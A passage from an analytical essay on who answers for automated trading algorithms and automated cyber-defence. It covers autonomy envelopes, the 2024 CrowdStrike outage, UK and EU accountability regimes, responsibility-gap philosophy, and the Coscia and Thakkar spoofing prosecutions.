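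Yazdinejad and colleagues write mainly about power grids. Their envelope lists permitted actions, equipment that the software may alter automatically only under emergency authority, time limits, and a safe state to fall back to if something fails. They add an escalation rule with four thresholds that the operator sets: a time limit, a minimum confidence, a maximum risk and a maximum effect on other organisations. Crossing any one of them requires the software to ask for permission or continue with reduced powers. Unlike the C/(C + H) rule, this one does not let very strong evidence justify a very costly action. It is therefore more cautious, and it is also easier to audit because nobody has to put a dollar value on an attack that never happened.

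The Security Autonomy Matrix, which Lenny Zeltser presents for SANS, a security training organisation, is the most practical of the three. It has a row for each security workflow and sets a separate level of autonomy for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An AI agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes freely but need approval for each deletion. If the team has the agent move messages into a recoverable quarantine instead, it can handle routine removals alone.

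The proposals differ most over urgent, irreversible actions. Zeltser would let the AI act alone only if its action can be reversed fast enough, so a person would have to approve these. Ghanem's paper is less consistent. It first describes reversibility as the defining property of actions inside the envelope, but its table of levels also includes urgent actions that are hard to reverse, provided a strong independent check exists. Yazdinejad and colleagues would base the decision on the thresholds, and only they treat effects on outsiders as a separate reason to stop.

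Yazdinejad and colleagues also limit how long an automatic action lasts unless a person renews it. Zeltser limits how long the permission lasts, and calls for an earlier review if the agent's model changes significantly or its record deteriorates, for example if it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. An organisation needs both limits. With only the first, a four-hour isolation could still run under a permission that nobody has reviewed since 2021.

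Official guidance conflicts with Ghanem on who should be accountable. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that the System Owner come from the team that maintains the platform and also authorise changes to it. Ghanem wants the accountable owner to be independent of the people who build or operate the models. An insider would understand the system better but would be approving their own team's work. RTS 6 addresses the same problem in trading by separating the trading desk from control functions.

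Zeltser would give agents more autonomy once they have a good record, and a speaker at the conference IT Brew covered suggested scoring how often a human reviewer agrees with the AI's decisions. This works better for laptops than for servers. To be 95% sure that an error rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 reviewed decisions without a mistake (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). A large company might collect those for laptops in a few months, but an organisation that sees two attacks a year on its payment server would need 150 years. For rare and serious cases, the record will have to come from exercises or from other organisations' data.

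None of the three proposals includes a test showing that its envelope reduces harm. Ghanem makes the testable prediction that, when there are many actions to check, auditing a sample of those taken within a well-designed envelope will catch more errors than asking people to approve every one.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

An organisation can set careful limits on its automatic responses and still be harmed if its vendor changes the software. For example, the Falcon sensor, made by the security company CrowdStrike, runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. Part of the sensor runs inside the core of Windows so that it can start early and block malicious programs, but a fault there can crash the whole computer.

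CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Its Rapid Response Content updates, which told the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for, did not go through these stages. CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data rather than code. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that they did not get the same internal tests and reviews as software.

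According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company released a new type of detection rule in February 2024 with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first live rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike issued a rule that did need it. The program that checked new rules was designed for a sensor that supplied 21 values, so it let the rule through. The sensor then tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

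According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and reversed it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the update disabled millions of Windows devices worldwide, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. Reversing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online.

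CrowdStrike trusted the new rule partly because four earlier rules of the same type had worked. This was weak evidence, since none of them had used the faulty field. An agent's good record on laptops is similarly weak evidence for giving it authority over servers.

CrowdStrike lists gradual release of every new rule among its remedies. It now sends each rule to a small test group and watches for crashes or a surge in false positives before sending it to wider groups. Customers can also choose when and where they receive these updates. The faulty rule caused a crash the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain kind of notification, so sending it to 1% of computers first would probably have revealed the problem quickly and could have spared the rest.

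Gradual release leaves the last computers to be updated without protection against a new attack for longer, which is why CrowdStrike had designed Rapid Response Content for speed. But the July update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and that could probably have waited an hour.

A new detection rule would be a material change under ESMA's test for trading algorithms, because it may alter how the sensor behaves. CrowdStrike's distinction between code and configuration was based on how it built the update and didn't account for what the update could do.

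### The edge of the defender's network

An automatic system normally has no permission to shut down the server behind an attack, and the definition of autonomous defence that CSET and the Turing Institute adopted excludes such action. A company can consent to outages only on its own network. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so the server may belong to a hospital or a small business. The defender cannot estimate C for a stranger's computer, may have no way to restore it, and would probably break the law by entering it.

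The network's edge is a useful legal boundary, but actions inside it can also harm outsiders. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of a power company that isolates a substation and unintentionally disrupts the grid of a neighbouring country, which might interpret the disruption as hostile. They recommend agreeing in advance how operators will notify each other.

*New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense* describes a law that Japan's parliament passed on 16 May 2025. It allows the police and the military, but not private companies, to gain access to the sources of cyber-attacks and neutralise them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expected this power to be ready by around November 2026, and Baker McKenzie expects the whole law to be in effect by 2027.

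In Japan, an independent panel must approve actions against hostile servers in advance, according to Security Affairs. However, Dark Reading's report on the bill said officers could act without the panel's explicit approval when time was short. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* describes the panel as approving or reviewing actions, so the panel can presumably review urgent ones afterwards.

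The panel approves each operation individually, whereas a policy authorisation covers a company's laptops. Individual approval suits actions that may damage other people's property or provoke another government. The protection it gives depends on how often officials invoke the exception for urgent cases. Time is short in most serious cyber-attacks, so if officials interpret urgency loosely, the panel could end up reviewing operations afterwards instead of approving them beforehand. The panel could guard against this by publishing how many operations went ahead without its approval, and why.

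### What trading rules require and cyber rules leave open

Much of the machinery in this section has a counterpart in trading, but the legal force behind it is very different.

| Control | In EU and UK trading | In cyber-defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before use | A designated person must authorise each deployment | The organisation decides, and a vendor may turn a feature on by default |
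| Limits on each action | RTS 6 requires five kinds of pre-trade control | Asset lists, time limits and caps depend on the product and the customer |
| Monitoring | Alerts within five seconds, with an independent team watching | No common time limit or rule on independence |
| Stopping the system | The firm must be able to cancel all its orders | Undo and release functions vary between products |
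| Changes | Material changes need testing and approval | CrowdStrike adopted gradual release of detection rules after its own failure |

No equivalent of RTS 6 requires these controls for automatic cyber-defence. The Australian guidance is only advice, and the EU's NIS2 directive makes boards approve measures against cyber-risk but does not set out how software may isolate a computer. Yazdinejad and colleagues find that the G7, the OECD and the United Nations have agreed on broad principles such as responsibility and transparency, but not on operational limits for automated defences.

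One reason for the difference is that a runaway trading algorithm immediately affects other investors, while a wrongly isolated laptop mostly harms the organisation that chose the software, which already has an incentive to be careful. Another is that networks vary more than orders do. A regulator can require every firm to have a price collar, but isolating a device for fifteen minutes, which is trivial in an office, could be dangerous in an operating theatre.

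These reasons are much weaker for vendors whose software runs on millions of computers, and for hospitals and power companies whose outages harm the public. A rule for these organisations could require tested rollback, gradual release of changes and a record of who approved the envelope, but let each organisation set its own confidence threshold. Vendors could also publish the number of automatic containments that customers later reversed as mistakes, because customers now have to choose C, H and a threshold without knowing how often the product is wrong.

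## Naming the people who answer

After a trading algorithm or a containment system does damage, the trader, the developer and the vendor may each have a plausible reason to blame one of the others. Some rules are meant to prevent this by making named people responsible for the policy before the system runs. UK trading rules name people at several levels, from a senior manager down to the owner of a single algorithm, while most cyber-defence rules assign responsibility only to the board.

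### The chain of names in a UK bank

| Person | What ties them to the algorithm | Who can act against them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior manager | A Statement of Responsibilities that includes algorithmic trading | The FCA and the PRA, which can fine or ban them |
| Approver of a deployment | The approval itself, which makes theirs a "certification function" | The employer, which must certify them every year, and the regulators if they break conduct rules |
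| Algorithm owner | An entry in the bank's inventory | Mainly the employer, unless they also hold one of the other roles |

The PRA expects a bank's board to identify which senior manager is responsible for algorithmic trading and to record this in that person's Statement of Responsibilities, the document that sets out what they answer for. This prevents the head of trading and the head of technology from each claiming they thought the other was responsible.

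A named manager is not automatically liable when an algorithm fails. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, a regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. The regulator has to prove both. Parliament originally put the burden on managers to show they had acted reasonably, but dropped that idea in 2016.

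Suppose a risk officer tells a senior manager that the New York desk has a limit on whole baskets of orders and the London desk does not. The manager asks for a plan, sets a deadline and follows up, but a trader enters a huge basket by mistake two days before the limit is due. Although the firm may well have broken the rules, the manager has a good defence, unlike one who read the same warning and did nothing for a year. The test is fair to people who are fixing a bad system they inherited, but it also gives managers a reason to produce paperwork that shows concern, whether or not it makes the algorithm safer.

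Certified staff rank below the senior managers, and the firm itself must assess them as fit and proper when they start and every year afterwards. The FCA's definition of certified staff includes anyone who approves the deployment of a trading algorithm, an amendment to one, or a combination of several. It also includes anyone who decides whether an algorithm complies with the firm's obligations, or who has significant responsibility for managing how that compliance is monitored. The rules also apply to algorithms the firm has bought, and using an existing algorithm on a new trading venue counts as a new deployment.

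The FCA has also set out who counts as an approver when several people sign. If a credit officer and an operations officer each approve a different aspect, both count. If a desk head and a deputy approve the same aspect, only the desk head counts, as the more senior. But the deputy counts too if the firm's procedures don't require the desk head to review the deputy's decision in detail.

The algorithm owner is usually the person who works most closely with the code. But the PRA's supervisory statement is addressed to firms, so the firm, rather than the regulator, may discipline an owner who neglects the job.

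### Britain may remove a layer

On 22 October 2026 the FCA and the PRA proposed to abolish the certification regime. Firms would no longer have to identify certified roles or reassess the people in them every year, according to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). Certified staff would also be removed from the public register. The consultation runs until 22 January 2027, and the regulators hope to make the change in the second half of that year, once Parliament has amended the underlying law.

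The whole regime covers about 139,000 people. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that removing certification should save firms £133 million a year. FIA EPTA (2025), which represents firms that trade with their own money, had already called annual re-certification unnecessary red tape and asked for fewer senior manager roles at firms with no clients. The request for fewer senior manager roles is less persuasive for algorithmic trading, since a firm without clients can still disrupt a market.

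RTS 6 separately requires an approver for each deployment, so algorithms would still have one after abolition. Firms would still have to check that staff are competent and honest, and conduct rules would still apply to staff. The yearly check would end, and the FCA's guidance on who counts as an approver when several people sign would presumably disappear too. That guidance would take almost no effort to keep and would be worth moving elsewhere.

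Another of the regulators' proposals, which could matter more, would scrap the "other overall responsibility" function, a senior manager role for executives who run an area that no other senior role covers. If a bank's head of electronic trading holds that role, the bank would have to give the responsibility to another senior manager, who may know less about the algorithms.

The proposals keep the duty of responsibility. Unlike several other roles, the chief operations role would still need a regulator's approval before appointment. DLA Piper's *Senior Managers And Certification Regime Reform* (2026) attributes this to the risks of frontier AI and cyber incidents, which often fall within that role.

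### Exams and signatures in the United States

FINRA, the US brokers' industry body, identifies responsible people at lower levels of a firm. Since January 2017 it has required brokers' staff to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy in shares, or if they supervise that work day to day. They have to pass a qualifying exam, and FINRA can suspend or bar them.

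The requirement covers only some programmers. In Regulatory Notice 16-21 (2016), FINRA explained that it wanted at least one registered person to understand both the intended strategy and the code that implements it. A lead developer who works out the design with the head trader must register, but a junior developer who codes a component to their specification does not have to. If a firm buys an algorithm and uses it without changes, the person who monitors its performance must register.

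FINRA's exam on trading rules addresses a weakness, since a trader may not understand the code and a programmer may not know that the resulting orders are illegal. But passing it does not show that someone can find a fault in a particular program. Unlike the PRA, FINRA also does not require firms to record an owner for each algorithm in an inventory.

The Market Access Rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's risk controls and supervisory procedures comply with the rule, and that the firm has reviewed them. The SEC found Knight Capital's certificate defective because it described the firm's processes without certifying that its controls complied. A chief executive who has to sign a specific statement has a reason to ask who checked it. In a large firm, however, the chief executive relies on many reports from other people, and signing can become another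 annual formality.

### What boards owe under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff implement them, and take training. EU countries must make it possible to hold these bodies liable if the organisation breaches its security duties.

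The strongest sanction against an individual is in Article 32. If one of the more critical organisations ignores a deadline to fix a serious failing, and other measures have not worked, an authority can ask for its chief executive or legal representative to be temporarily banned from managerial functions. The ban ends when the organisation complies, so it can help get a failing fixed but has little use as a punishment for one bad automated decision.

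A separate EU regulation, DORA, gives the management bodies of banks and trading firms ultimate responsibility for technology risk. Neither law requires an organisation to name the person who approved a particular containment policy. A hospital board could approve a forty-page security plan without being told that the software is allowed to disconnect a ward's computers. The board would be accountable for the plan even though none of its members had considered that decision.

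### The security chiefs of Uber and SolarWinds

Two American cases made security chiefs worry that they would personally pay for their companies' breaches. Neither was about an automated defence.

In November 2016 Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating a data breach at the company. Ten days later he learned that hackers had since taken data on about 57 million users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its programme for rewarding researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

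The jury convicted Uber's security chief for a cover-up, without deciding whether Uber's defences were adequate or whether a security chief is accountable for a system that fails.

The SolarWinds case came closer to that question. Hackers working for Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's network-management software, which customers then installed. In 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, arguing that they had misled investors about weak security and that the company's poor cybersecurity breached its duty to maintain internal accounting controls. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the accounting-controls argument, but allowed a fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website to continue. The SEC alleged that the statement described far better passwords and access controls than the company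 had.

The SEC dropped its remaining claims in November 2025, so no court decided whether Brown had committed fraud. The case also left unsettled how far a security chief can rely on a public statement that colleagues helped to write.

Both prosecutions and lawsuits of this kind depend on what people told others about security. A security chief who approves a reckless isolation policy but describes it honestly would face little risk from either precedent, possibly less than a cautious one who signs an inaccurate description of the policy.

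### Buying a system does not transfer the duty

Many organisations rent the software that acts for them. In EU trading, ESMA holds that a firm using someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely" responsible for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. The regulator can therefore hold the firm accountable even if the supplier is outside the EU and has no authorisation there.

A firm's responsibility for a rented algorithm would mean little if the firm couldn't see how it works or stop it. ESMA therefore expects the contract to give the firm continuing access to information about how the algorithm works and performs, including data, test documents and records. The firm must also be able to monitor, suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent or help, so that it can halt a malfunctioning algorithm immediately, even when the supplier's support desk is closed.

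A firm that uses a supplier's system cannot meet some technical requirements itself, because only the supplier controls the system. For those requirements, the firm can rely on a contract in which the supplier promises that the system complies. If the supplier breaks that promise, the firm is still answerable to the regulator but has a claim against the supplier. ESMA also expects the firm to help choose the pre-trade limits rather than accept the supplier's settings. If the firm outsources risk management, even to a sister company, someone inside the firm must still help set those limits.

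A broker that lets clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's code is also responsible for ensuring that those clients comply with the algorithmic trading rules. A client that is itself an authorised investment firm is responsible as well, so the broker and client each answer to their own national regulator. If the client is not subject to MiFID II, the broker alone is responsible.

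This arrangement always gives a regulator a firm to pursue, but a small customer may not be able to get the access it needs from a large vendor. The problem is probably growing. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rated as highly material, and only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a supplier.

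Cyber-defence customers often have less control. CrowdStrike's customers, for example, could not delay the detection rule that caused the July 2024 crash. If ESMA's standard had applied to them, they would have needed a way to suspend such rules. The FCA has moved a little in this direction. Its AI guidance suggests that firms seek a contractual right to be notified of model updates, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

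### Where the EU AI Act stops

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and this duty seems as if it should apply here. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

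These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of those does not include AI-based algorithmic trading. ESMA notes that the list is subject to annual review, so this could change. A trading system might still have to meet lighter transparency duties if it interacts directly with people, but an algorithm that sends orders to an exchange normally doesn't.

The list does include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. But recital 55 of the Act says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so software that only defends a power company's network would probably not qualify. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding.

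Software that isolates an infected office laptop at a power company is clearly outside the category. The word "solely" makes the case harder for an agent that can also open a circuit breaker to contain an attack. That agent controls the physical supply, so the company could not safely assume that the exclusion applies. A simple playbook in which a person wrote every step may fall outside the Act altogether, because it may not meet the definition of an AI system.

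Leaving trading off the list is defensible because RTS 6 already covers the subject in more detail, but cyber-defence has no equivalent standard.

### Can a person fairly answer for a machine?

The rules assume that it is fair to make a named person answer for something a machine did in a few microseconds. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias challenged this assumption for machines that learn while in use. Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they control it, which requires them to know how it will behave and to be able to influence it. A machine that learns changes the rules it follows, so its maker and operator may be unable to predict its behaviour even in principle. Nobody then has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

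Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to design machines, whether to use them and who should answer for them. It is fair to hold someone accountable for choosing to release a machine they know they can't predict. This seems right about accountability, but it does less to justify blaming them for the particular harm the machine causes.

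Speed alone does not create Matthias's responsibility gap. Knight's Power Peg code ran exactly as written, and a test would have shown what it did, so somebody could have predicted its trades even though nobody could have approved each one. An action envelope also narrows the gap for learning systems. For example, the approver can know that software will reject any order above £1 million, even without knowing what price the algorithm will choose.

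Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the reverse, that people too readily find someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compared human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who had little control over what a technological system did takes the blame for it, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts emphasised operators' errors, but a light on the control panel had led the operators to believe a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

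Obvious candidates to be held accountable include a trader told to supervise thousands of orders a second, a compliance officer who signs for an algorithm they can't read, and a security chief whose board keeps refusing requests for staff.

The best reply to Elish's argument is that some operators do have control, and excusing them all would remove a reason to be careful. Citigroup's trader in May 2022 could have read the correct total on the screen, although the bank's controls were also weak. Elish's argument is strongest where the operator could not have done better, so an investigator should ask what a competent person would have done with the same screen and in the same time.

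Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a test that does not depend on anyone's being present when the machine acts. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
- **Tracing:** its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do, and who understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

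Knight failed the first condition, because its customers wanted a certain number of shares and Power Peg kept buying after they had them. It probably failed the second too, since by 2012 nobody in charge seems to have understood what the disused code would do if it ran again. A well-tested algorithm with sensible operating limits and a knowledgeable owner could meet both conditions while trading far too fast for the owner to watch.

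The main objection is that the conditions are vague. A bank's customers, shareholders and regulator may have conflicting reasons, and it is unclear which ones its algorithm should track or how to measure whether it does. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the idea more practical in *Meaningful human control* (2022). They proposed, among other things, that designers state explicitly where the system may operate, and that a person's responsibility be proportionate to their ability and authority to control it. The first proposal resembles an action envelope. The second gives an organisation a way to check whether it has named the right person, but doesn't resolve the conflict between different people's reasons.

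### What the named person needs

An algorithm's owner should first know what it is for, what its limits are and which conditions it hasn't been tested in, but doesn't need to be able to write the code. An article on Mondaq argues that people feel less ownership of an AI system when they are remote from its decisions, can't see how it works and share responsibility for it with several departments, and that this makes them less likely to intervene when something feels wrong. Naming an owner solves only the problem of shared responsibility, and only if the other departments tell the owner what they know.

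The person also needs the authority to refuse a deployment. One way to check is to ask whether they have ever stopped one the business wanted, and what happened to them afterwards. An algorithm owner whose bonus depends on launching by Friday may have the formal power to delay until Monday but not feel able to use it.

Firms can easily overlook whether a named owner has enough time for the role, because an organisation chart does not show it. Someone who owns 60 algorithms, each changed 20 times a year, has 1,200 changes a year to consider. At half an hour each, that takes 600 hours, or about a third of a working year. If the same person also runs a trading desk, they will probably approve most changes after reading only the title. The firm could name more owners, reduce the number of changes, or give the owner staff to review them.

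Smaller firms have less money for staff and tools. Kirui (2025), in *UK Watchdog Puts Algo Trading Firms’ Risk Controls Under the Microscope*, reports that larger firms in the FCA's review of algorithmic trading tended to produce more complete self-assessments, while smaller ones often left gaps. A small firm can name a responsible person as easily as a large one, but may be unable to afford an independent tester to support them.

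### Penalties for individuals are rare

The closest British precedent comes from banking IT. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. A technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent operated the platform. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed this outsourcing adequately. Abarca had relied too heavily on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. A senior manager who accepts an algorithm vendor's assurances without checking them could face a similar case.

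In the United States, the SEC has used the Market Access Rule against individuals at least once. In 2014 the broker Wedbush Securities agreed to pay $2.44 million over weak controls on customers' trading, and two of its executives agreed to pay more than $85,000 combined. The SEC had accused Wedbush of failing to keep exclusive control of settings on the platforms its customers used.

Penalties against individuals are exceptions. The SEC acted only against the firm in its 2013 Knight case, and British regulators penalised only the firm over Citigroup's mistaken basket. There seems to be no public case in which a UK regulator has penalised a senior manager over a malfunctioning trading algorithm, or in which any authority has penalised someone for approving a bad automatic containment policy.

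Naming people may still be useful when penalties are rare. Managers may take more care because they know they could be penalised, and some consequences, such as a warning or a lost bonus, usually stay private. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the senior managers regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved individual behaviour. But those firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey did not compare the number of accidents before and after the regime began. The argument that naming reduces failures is therefore based mostly on incentives and on what managers say about themselves.

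### The British argument over "reasonable steps"

The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, brought these questions into a wider debate about AI. Its author was the FCA executive Sheldon Mills, and his remit was retail finance, such as savings and mortgages. Mills set out five roles for people, from operators who use AI as a tool to observers who monitor its results while it acts within agreed limits. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) quotes his view that firms and individuals remain accountable even where a model's behaviour is partly outside their direct control. Mills also expected accountability to become harder to demonstrate as people move towards observing. *The Mills Review* says in its foreword that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well" with the current framework.

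HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports some firms' objection that it is unduly burdensome to make senior managers answer for AI they don't fully understand. The FCA's guidance of 19 October 2026 partly addresses this by saying that managers need not be experts in every technical detail, but must understand enough to oversee and challenge the use of AI in their area. The FCA also found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

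Regulators have considered and rejected creating a senior manager role for AI, which would have been simpler. Addleshaw Goddard expects that in many firms the responsibility will fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs technology. That may suit a chatbot, but it is a poor fit for a trading algorithm if the head of trading decides what the algorithm does and profits from it. Under the FCA's guidance, it is good practice for senior managers to answer for AI in their own business areas, which would keep the head of trading responsible.

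The guidance also warns against relying too much on a person to catch a model's mistakes. If people often have to intervene, the firm should consider changing the model or its use. In May, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had also questioned reliance on a human in the loop, as Alexander reported. The FCA's September review of frontier AI in cyber resilience similarly tells firms to consider who owns decisions about using the technology, although firms still described human oversight as critical, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

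None of this settles what counts as reasonable steps for a manager who only observes. The guidance creates no new requirements, and the lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026) that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects. The FCA has some time to work this out, since only 2% of firms in its 2026 survey with the Bank of England reported using AI agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to carry out tasks such as executing trades.

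But high-speed traders have been observers, in Mills's sense, for well over a decade, and RTS 6 gives their managers a fairly concrete list of steps. A manager who supervises an AI agent elsewhere in the bank has no such list, and may first learn from an enforcement notice which steps were reasonable.

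## How courts tie an algorithm's acts to a person's intent

A regulator can fine a firm for weak controls without proving what anyone was thinking, but other legal claims depend on somebody's state of mind. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, and a trader who wants to escape a contract made by mistake may have to show that the other side knew about the mistake. When two programs trade with each other, nobody is thinking about the trade at the time, so courts have asked what people knew and wanted when they wrote, commissioned or ran the program.

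### Coscia: a program built to cancel

Spoofing means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone trades against it. The order gives other traders a false impression of supply or demand, and the spoofer profits from their reaction. The US Congress banned spoofing in 2010. Intent is part of the definition because placing an order and later cancelling it is otherwise legal.

The futures trader Michael Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. The appeal judgment in his case, the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), describes one round of trading in copper futures, with prices in the exchange's own units:

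1. The program offered to sell five contracts at 32755, which was above the market price.
2. It placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, so demand seemed to be rising.
3. Another trader bought the five contracts at 32755.
4. The program bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765, so the price seemed to be falling.
5. It bought its five contracts at 32750 and cancelled the large orders.

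This took about two-thirds of a second and earned the smallest possible price step on each of the five contracts. The programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times, and Coscia made $1.4 million.

The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that acted "like a decoy" and would "pump" the market. Park understood this to mean getting other firms' algorithms to react. The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds. It also cancelled them if anyone traded with part of a large order, or when the small order was complete. A large order could therefore trade in full only if somebody took all of it at once.

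The trading records fitted Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), 35.61% of Coscia's small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones were. Just 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and that his were real orders that anyone quick enough could trade with. This was a serious argument, because the cancellation rate alone does not distinguish a spoofer from an honest market maker. The court answered that an ordinary trader cancels because of something that happens after placing the order, whereas Coscia had meant from the start to cancel his large orders. It inferred his intent from the program's cancellation rules, Park's evidence and the trading records. When investigators asked about those rules, Coscia,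 who had commissioned the program, said, "That's just how it was programmed."

A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeal court upheld the conviction. An order counts as spoofing only if the trader intends to cancel it when placing it. Coscia's programs placed more than 450,000 large orders, and he cannot have thought about each one. In effect, the court treated the intent behind the programs' design as present in every order they placed. The same reasoning applies to policy authorisation, since a person who approves a rule instead of individual orders also answers for those orders.

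In August 2025, the same court strengthened the fraud part of this reasoning in a case against three former JPMorgan traders. The traders argued that their spoof orders had not misrepresented an essential part of any bargain. The court rejected this argument and treated spoofing as a scheme to defraud, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* (2025).

### Thakkar: writing a tool for somebody else

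Jitesh Thakkar ran Edge Financial Technologies, a small software company in Illinois. One customer was Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. Many people blame Sarao for the Flash Crash of May 2010, but he used Edge's software for spoofing in 2013, so it played no part in the crash.

The software included a "Back-of-Book" function. On the CME, orders at the same price trade in order of arrival, and an order goes to the back of the queue if the trader increases its size. Whenever enough new orders had joined the queue behind Sarao's, the function reduced his order by one contract and then increased it by one. This kept the order visible but unlikely to trade. If part of it did trade, the function immediately cancelled the rest.

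US prosecutors charged Thakkar in 2018 with conspiracy and two counts of spoofing. At the trial in April 2019, Sarao, the main prosecution witness, denied agreeing with Thakkar to spoof, according to FinanceFeeds' *Software developer accused of spoofing secures partial acquittal* (2019). The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy. The jury could not agree on whether he had aided Sarao's spoofing, though ten of the twelve jurors favoured acquittal. The government then dropped the case, Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reported.

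Thakkar's lawyers said the software had legitimate uses, and compared him to someone who sells a phone that a customer later uses in a drug deal. Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions* says the comparison may be too simple. A phone seller does not build the phone to the dealer's specification, though even an unusual specification does not prove that the developer knew what the software was for. The judge had refused to instruct the jury on wilful blindness, the principle that someone who deliberately avoids learning an obvious fact can be treated as knowing it.

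In a parallel civil case, Edge settled with the CFTC, the US futures regulator, in 2020 without admitting wrongdoing. In the *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found that Edge knew Sarao planned to spoof. The court cited the company's own statement of work, which recorded that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit" on the spoof orders, meaning that he did not want anyone to trade with them. Edge had to pay $72,600, three times the $24,200 it had gained. Rosen (2020) reported in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar* that the CFTC had agreed to dismiss its claims against Thakkar personally.

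The CFTC's case against an Illinois software firm ended in a settlement, so nobody tested the evidence at a trial. The agency's enforcement director therefore overstated the result in *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) by saying the case established that companies can be civilly liable for aiding spoofing in this way.

Coscia both commissioned his program and used it, so evidence of its purpose was also evidence of his intent. If a developer only writes the tool, prosecutors must also prove what the developer knew about the customer's plans. This gives developers a reason not to ask about those plans, unless courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

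Engineers can face claims over trades they did not make. In April 2026 a court approved the settlement of the CFTC's case against Nishad Singh, the former head of engineering at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bennett (2026), in *CFTC Settlement in Singh Matter Highlights Cooperation Credit*, notes that the CFTC brought fraud and aiding-and-abetting claims against him even though he did not trade. Singh paid no civil penalty because he had cooperated.

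### Quoine v B2C2: a price 250 times too high

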